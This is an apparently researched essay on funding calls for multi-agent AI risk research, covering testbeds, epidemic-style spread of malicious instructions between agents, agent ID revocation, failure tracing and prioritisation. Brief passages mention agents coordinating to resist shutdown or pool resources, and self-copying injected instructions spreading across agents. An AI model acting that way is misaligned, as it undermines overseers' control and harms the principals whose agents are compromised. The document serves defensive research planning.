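Five runs are too few to find rare failures. If one run in 50 ends in a crash, five runs will miss it about 90% of the time, while 250 runs will miss it less than 1% of the time. But agents on the small model might crash for reasons that don't apply to better agents, or might never crash. Extra runs would not fix either problem.

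Schmidt Sciences suggests using smaller models trained to imitate the leading ones. A team could run the same scenarios with both kinds, and use the cheap runs to sharpen an estimate from the expensive ones. Suppose it does *n* runs with the leading model and *N* with the small one, including the same *n* scenarios, and that the two models' results have correlation *ρ* across scenarios. With the best weighting, the combined estimate of an average, such as the average price, is as precise as one from

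*n* / [1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

runs with the leading model. For $500,000, the team could replace one of its five expensive runs with 50 cheap ones:

| Correlation between the two models' results | Five expensive runs | Four expensive and 50 cheap runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | equivalent to 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | equivalent to 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | equivalent to 15.7 |

The cheap runs are worth doing only if the correlation between their results and those of the expensive runs is above about 0.47. Four shared scenarios are far too few to measure that correlation, so the team would have to measure it in smaller populations and hope that it holds in larger ones. The method also helps little with studying rare crashes, since the four expensive runs would probably contain none.

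### Testing external validity

A simulation can match past data simply because its builders adjusted it until it did. Predicting something that hasn't happened yet is a much better test. Suppose a real marketplace plans to choose half of its product categories at random and hold all offers in them for a minute before delivering them. Before the change, the researchers publish the testbed's prediction that the share of purchases going to the first offer will fall from 80% to 45%.

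If the real share falls to 50%, the testbed's prediction was accurate. If it stays at 80%, the testbed left out something important, perhaps that buyers' agents take whichever offer is listed first. The other half of the categories has no delay and serves as a control group, which the studies of Moltbook's rule changes lacked.

One success could be luck. Random guessing about whether each of ten changes would raise or lower some quantity would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, and at least nine right about 1% of the time. A longer record would also show where the testbed fails. It might predict prices well but fraud badly. The funders specifically want to know under which conditions to trust a simulation's results.

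Reproducing a famous event is weaker evidence with language models than it was with older simulations. Agents in a simulated futures market might start a sell-off because their training data includes accounts of the Flash Crash. Researchers could change the names, dates and prices and check whether the crash still happens, though a model might still recognise the pattern.

The best data for these tests belong to companies, which can join a project only as partners. A marketplace has little reason to help if the results might show that its customers are getting bad deals. The funders could make it easier to get these data by favouring projects that already have a company as a partner.

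Testbeds also have to outlast the models they start with. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year project. A finding about one model may be obsolete by the time it is published, but a testbed that lets others substitute newer models would still be useful.

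### The science of agent networks

Research on agent networks is about whether measurements of individual agents and the connections between them can predict what the population will do. This is relevant to the weak claim about isolated testing because, if tests of single agents are not enough, a good theory would specify what else to measure.

The funders are interested in phase transitions, which are sudden changes in a whole population when some quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes. The spread of malicious instructions has such a threshold, where *R*, the average number of others that each compromised agent compromises, reaches 1. Below it, researchers can turn the earlier formula for the size of an outbreak around and work out *R* from the average size *s*:

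*R* = 1 − 1/*s*.

A project could release a harmless self-copying message 200 times in a testbed. If the messages reach 400 agents in total, *s* is 2 and *R* is 0.5, so agents could have nearly twice as many contacts before outbreaks started to grow. If they reach 2,000 agents, *R* is 0.9, and about 11% more contacts would be enough for outbreaks to start growing. Epidemiologists use similar reasoning with small measles outbreaks to estimate how close a vaccinated population is to a large outbreak.

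A good result would be a threshold estimated with 100 agents that also holds for 10,000 agents on models from several developers. Even then, the estimate would be too optimistic, because a real attacker would use a more persuasive text than the test's harmless message. Testing outside a testbed would also require many separate owners to agree.

The best existing work covers parts of this problem. *Mind Viruses* covers how instructions spread, Ashery and colleagues study tipping points, and Sourbut and colleagues study what principals can lose. Nobody has yet combined such results into a forecast and tested it on a large mixed population.

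The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* lists related questions the foundation would like to fund outside the call. One is whether agents that learn from each other's output come to share more weaknesses. Researchers could train five models from different families partly on each other's text and measure the correlation between their errors before and after. If it rose from 0.26, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found between families, to 0.6, the five models would go from being equivalent to about 2.5 independent models to about 1.5.

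The foundation expects that results informative about advanced AI will be hard to get, so it wants applicants to explain why their findings should carry over to large, complex systems of advanced agents.

Some groups may also have dangerous abilities or goals that none of their members has. Schmidt Sciences gives the examples of agents coordinating to resist shutdown or accumulating resources together. Testing for such abilities and goals is difficult because even twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups overall. A useful method would have to pick out the few groups worth testing, for example by using records of which agents already work together.

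The same difficulty affects attempts to define a collective agent. The funders consider existing definitions impractical, including earlier work by Jørgensen and colleagues, because some need far too many observations and interventions and others rely on abstractions that are hard to apply to real systems. With a better definition, two teams could analyze the same logs with the resources they have and would reach the same verdict.

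### Agent infrastructure and oversight

For infrastructure, the funders ask how to make existing protocols safer, whereas Scaling Trust mostly develops new tools. The funders argue that protocols such as A2A tend to be designed for usefulness first and security second, but that a replacement would struggle because firms prefer the protocol that other firms already use. This argument favors Google, which introduced A2A, but it is also reasonable, since a fix to a common protocol can help everyone who installs it.

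One project could study how to cancel an agent's ID. Suppose a thief uses a stolen ID to make five deals a minute, and other agents update their lists of cancelled IDs once an hour. The thief could make up to 300 more deals after the cancellation. Updating every minute would reduce this to at most five, but would require 60 times as many updates. If the agent has 10,000 other copies, the issuer also has to decide whether a fault in one copy justifies cancelling the rest.

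A good result would be a procedure that A2A's maintainers adopt and whose delay and cost are known. The best model is *A2ABreak*, whose authors already work with those maintainers.

Research on oversight aims to detect harmful coordination, trace failures to their source, show people what a population is doing and limit the damage. These methods have to work when each principal holds only part of the record. A project could develop a tool that traces a failed delivery through three firms' logs without requiring any firm to publish its own. Researchers could test the tool by planting faults and checking whether it finds them.

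Failures in teams of agents were hard to trace even with complete logs. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which the call cites, the best method identified the responsible agent about half the time and the exact step about one time in seven. Newer models can probably do better, but the task would be harder if the logs were split between firms.

### Other research agendas

In their 2025 survey, Hammond and colleagues recommended evaluating how models behave in groups, developing technical ways to reduce the risks, and collaborating with fields such as economics and evolutionary theory. They also discussed governance, including liability for harm that several agents cause together. The 2026 call takes up most of the technical recommendations but excludes work that advocates particular policies or laws, so others will have to turn its results into rules.

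The experiment with shuffled posts in *Agentic Microphysics* (April 2026) showed how well researchers can find causes in small interactions by changing one condition at a time. But ten on/off conditions have 1,024 combinations, and some effects may appear only in large populations. Small experiments could show which conditions matter, and a few expensive runs could then test whether they still matter in large populations.

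*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025) works through imagined scenarios, including one about a smart electricity grid. If agents in 100,000 homes all waited for the same cheap hour and then switched on 2 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 200 megawatts, even though each household made a sensible choice. Scenarios take little effort and can reveal risks before anyone has built the system, but they can't show how likely those risks are.

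Trout and colleagues want scenarios that are precise enough to price. Each would define the event, describe how losses spread between firms, and estimate the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. For agent populations, these estimates would mostly be guesses at present, but writing them down would let others check and correct them, which is harder to do with a scenario that has no numbers.

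### Who should pay for the research?

Trout and colleagues make an informed guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study emergent multi-agent failures full-time. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing, the call's $10 million would pay for fifty researchers for a year, which on this estimate could double the field for that year.

They argue for shared funding because everyone gains from understanding correlated losses, but no firm gains enough to pay for the research alone. Suppose a good model of such losses costs $10 million and would save each of 40 insurers $1 million. The model is worth four times its cost, but any insurer that paid for it alone would lose $9 million, so each would rather wait for the others to pay.

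Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers should fund the work together, with some encouragement from governments. American insurers already do this for road safety through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs crash tests. But insurers currently deal with correlated AI losses partly by excluding them from their policies, and an insurer that won't pay for a loss has little reason to study it. Research on those losses, and on harm to people who have no insurance, most needs public or charitable money. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

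Some of the research doesn't need outside funding. Marketplace operators have their own reasons to prevent crashes, and security companies can sell defences against prompt injection. The funders acknowledge that market forces will solve some of the problems, and they ask applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the ones they propose to study.

A large expert survey gives some reason to spend the money elsewhere. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe or the five that most worried the panel. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and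 the centralisation of power were in the top five on both measures.

The experts ranked multi-agent risks outside the top five but still considered them serious. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they gave these risks a 5–10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Taken literally, a 5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, so the call would pay for itself by removing 0.2% of the risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do. If the experts' estimate was 100 times too high, the call would have to remove 20% of the risk to pay for itself, which would be a lot for a few dozen grants to achieve.

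The categories may also have lowered the ranking of multi-agent risks. One panellist described them as a catalyst for other risks more than a separate risk, so a cyberattack by a group of agents could easily be counted under cyberattacks instead. The panel also answered before Moltbook opened and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Many of the experts were interested in multi-agent risks, and 109 of the 272 said they had expertise in them. That is more than twice Trout's estimate for the whole field, but most of the 109 presumably work mainly on other things.

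More importantly for funders, the Delphi study did not measure how much research would help. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked research priorities in AI reliability and security by multiplying each topic's importance by how tractable experts thought it was. Work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. Research on a moderately severe risk can be a good use of money if few people work on it and progress seems possible.

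Another objection is that the field is repeating old research. La Malfa and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) that much work on groups of language models borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems research without its principles, and risks revisiting problems the older field has already addressed. This objection has some merit. In the contract net protocol of 1980, one program announced a task, others bid for it, and the announcing program chose a winner, much as agents now delegate work to each other. Jensen and Lesser's warning about improving single agents dates from 2002.

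The call cites some of this older work, including Huberman's 1988 collection, but applicants could still repeat it. To avoid that, they could compare every new method with the best one from before language models. If a 1990s auction rule shares out computing time as well as a negotiation among language models does, the negotiation isn't worth running. Designers of the older methods usually wrote the agents' rules themselves, so those methods are less likely to help where agents can mistake a stranger's message for an instruction, or where thousands of agents share one model's mistakes.
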